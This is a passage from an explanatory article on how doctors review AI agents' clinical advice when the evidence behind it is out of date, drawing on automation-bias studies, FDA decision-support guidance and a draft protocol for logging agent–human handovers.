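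These results fit the wider literature. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 50 doctors in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Handing a decision to a person can therefore replace an AI's correct answer with a wrong one.

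### Why outdated evidence is harder to catch

None of these trials was designed to test advice that used to be right. Such advice is probably harder for a reviewer to question. A radiologist can compare the AI's diagnosis with the scan, but a doctor who reviews the old beta-blocker advice sees a genuine guideline and a patient whose record doesn't contradict it. The contrary evidence is in trial reports that neither the agent nor the doctor has read. Showing the agent's reasoning wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reasoning is sound and only the guideline is out of date.

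The agent may also flag nothing, and people tend to look less carefully when that happens. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with AI.

The doctor may have learned the same old rule, since many doctors trained when nobody questioned lifelong beta-blockers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how a person and an AI can share an error. In 5,264 assisted diagnoses of lung tissue, the AI was wrong 120 times, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error 93 times. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. The AI therefore rarely misled the pathologists, but their review caught few of its errors.

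The calculation for a literature search also works for a doctor's approval. Suppose a recommendation has a 22.2% chance of being out of date, and doctors wrongly object to 5% of recommendations that are still valid. If the doctor would notice 80% of real changes, approval lowers the chance to 5.7%. If the doctor learned the old rule and would notice only 20% of them, approval lowers it only to 19.4%, but the clinic's log would show the same approval in both cases.

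Checking the source won't help if the doctor opens the same 2015 guideline the agent used, because that repeats the agent's check along with its errors. A pharmacist who works from the current NICE guideline would be a more useful second reader.

Experience may not correct the error either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or poorly responsive to a new drug. The labels were wrong, because 70% of both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each result immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly responsive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. The doctors knew nothing else about the patients, and no comparison group worked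 without labels, so the effect could be smaller in practice, although a doctor who prescribes beta-blockers gets far less feedback than these doctors did.

Routine use of AI might also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Sánchez describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so other changes could explain the drop. Something similar could happen with guidelines if doctors stop reading new ones because they expect the agent to.

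Outside medicine, too, people can approve actions based on outdated information. In February 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *Newsweek* reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. The cause is unsettled, but if the intelligence was out of date, a person's approval would not have updated it.

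### What US regulators expect a doctor to be able to check

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the assumption that a professional can check its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which sets out four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
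2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

An agent that renewed prescriptions by itself would probably fail the third condition. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that software describe its method, data and supporting studies in plain language, and tell the professional when patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a proper review, and the FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias. The agency still hasn't defined which decisions count as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision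 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The guidance, which is not binding, also partly addresses how current the sources are. It recommends that software identify its sources, for example "clinical practice guidelines with the date or version". For drug information, several of the FDA's examples refer to the current version of the approved labelling.

The doctor would learn from a date or version that the clinic's guideline is the 2015 edition, but not that a newer one exists or that later trials contradict it. The doctor could independently review the basis for the renewal, confirm that the guideline supports lifelong treatment, and approve the renewal as routine when it should have prompted a conversation.

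Old sources can also make a choice look simpler than it is. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2015 guideline, the patient with an ejection fraction of 57% has only one option, although stopping is now reasonable too.

The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions. The FDA's web page gives the date only as "January 2026", so an agent that had saved the first version couldn't tell from that date that a second one existed.

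### What should a handover contain?

A useful handover gives the doctor the information the old guideline leaves out. The table shows what the agent could send about the beta-blocker renewal.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | The clinic's 2015 guideline recommends a beta-blocker for life after a heart attack |
| Its validity period or last check | In doubt since 2024 for patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or above; the guideline gives no search date |
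| What may have changed | Pooled trials found no evident benefit for these patients, and NICE now suggests discussing whether to stop after 12 months |
| The action at stake | Renew metoprolol for one month or for a year; the patient has a week's supply left |
| What would settle the doubt | A check for angina, rhythm disorders and high blood pressure, then a conversation with the patient about stopping |

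The last row is the easiest to leave out, but without it the doctor has to work out how to respond to the warning. The row also shows who can resolve the doubt. Another literature search wouldn't resolve it, because the trials leave both options open and the choice depends partly on what the patient wants.

The doctor should be able to check the agent's account quickly. The agent can help by linking to the exact passage in the current guideline and to the main result of each trial. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in breast screening partly because it marks a particular spot for the person reading the scan to look at. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Nobody has tested whether easy checking explains that success, but it is still sensible to make a handover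 easy to check.

The handover should also name both options and give the reasons for each. In this case, a message such as "The guideline may be out of date, please decide" might lead a doctor to stop a drug that the patient should keep taking. A similar message led clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues to leave more patients untreated.

Another option is for the doctor to decide before seeing the agent's advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people compared faces and saw the AI's advice only after they had started the task. Their overall performance didn't improve significantly. Those who could request advice were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong. The participants weren't clinicians, but the result is a reason not to rely on the order alone.

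### Recording what the agent and the doctor did

If the renewal later turns out to be a mistake, the clinic will need to know whether the agent asked for help, what it showed the doctor and what the doctor changed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), proposes a common format for these records. Their company, Brightbeam AI, published the draft in June 2026. It presents a design with two working software versions, not a trial, so it provides no evidence that such records lead to better decisions.

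In CHAP, every accepted message goes into a log that software can add to but not rewrite. When an agent declines to decide, the log records this as an abstention, so nobody mistakes it for a crash or a missed deadline. Passing the decision to somebody else is a separate event, called an escalation. If the doctor edits the agent's proposal, the log keeps the original, the exact changes and the doctor's reason. It can also record whether the doctor reworded the agent's decision or replaced it with a different one.

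CHAP's core format has no field for a validity period, so a clinic would have to add one. Shahid and colleagues also acknowledge that the protocol can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

One example policy from Shahid and colleagues would be risky when evidence is out of date. It skips human review, or reviews only a sample, when the model's confidence is at least 85%, unless the task is critical or the agent is still on trial. Models often repeat old answers with full confidence, so this policy could let outdated answers through without review. Shahid and colleagues leave such policies to each organisation, so a clinic could base its own on the date of the last evidence search instead.

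CHAP also lets an agent ask a short question with a deadline and a default answer that applies if nobody replies. For the beta-blocker, a safe default would be to provide a short supply and ask again.

The log can also help the clinic find outdated advice. If several doctors replace "renew for a year" with "discuss stopping", the clinic should check the guideline even if no new trial has triggered a review. A long run of approvals is much weaker evidence that the guideline is current, since the doctors may all have learned the same rule.
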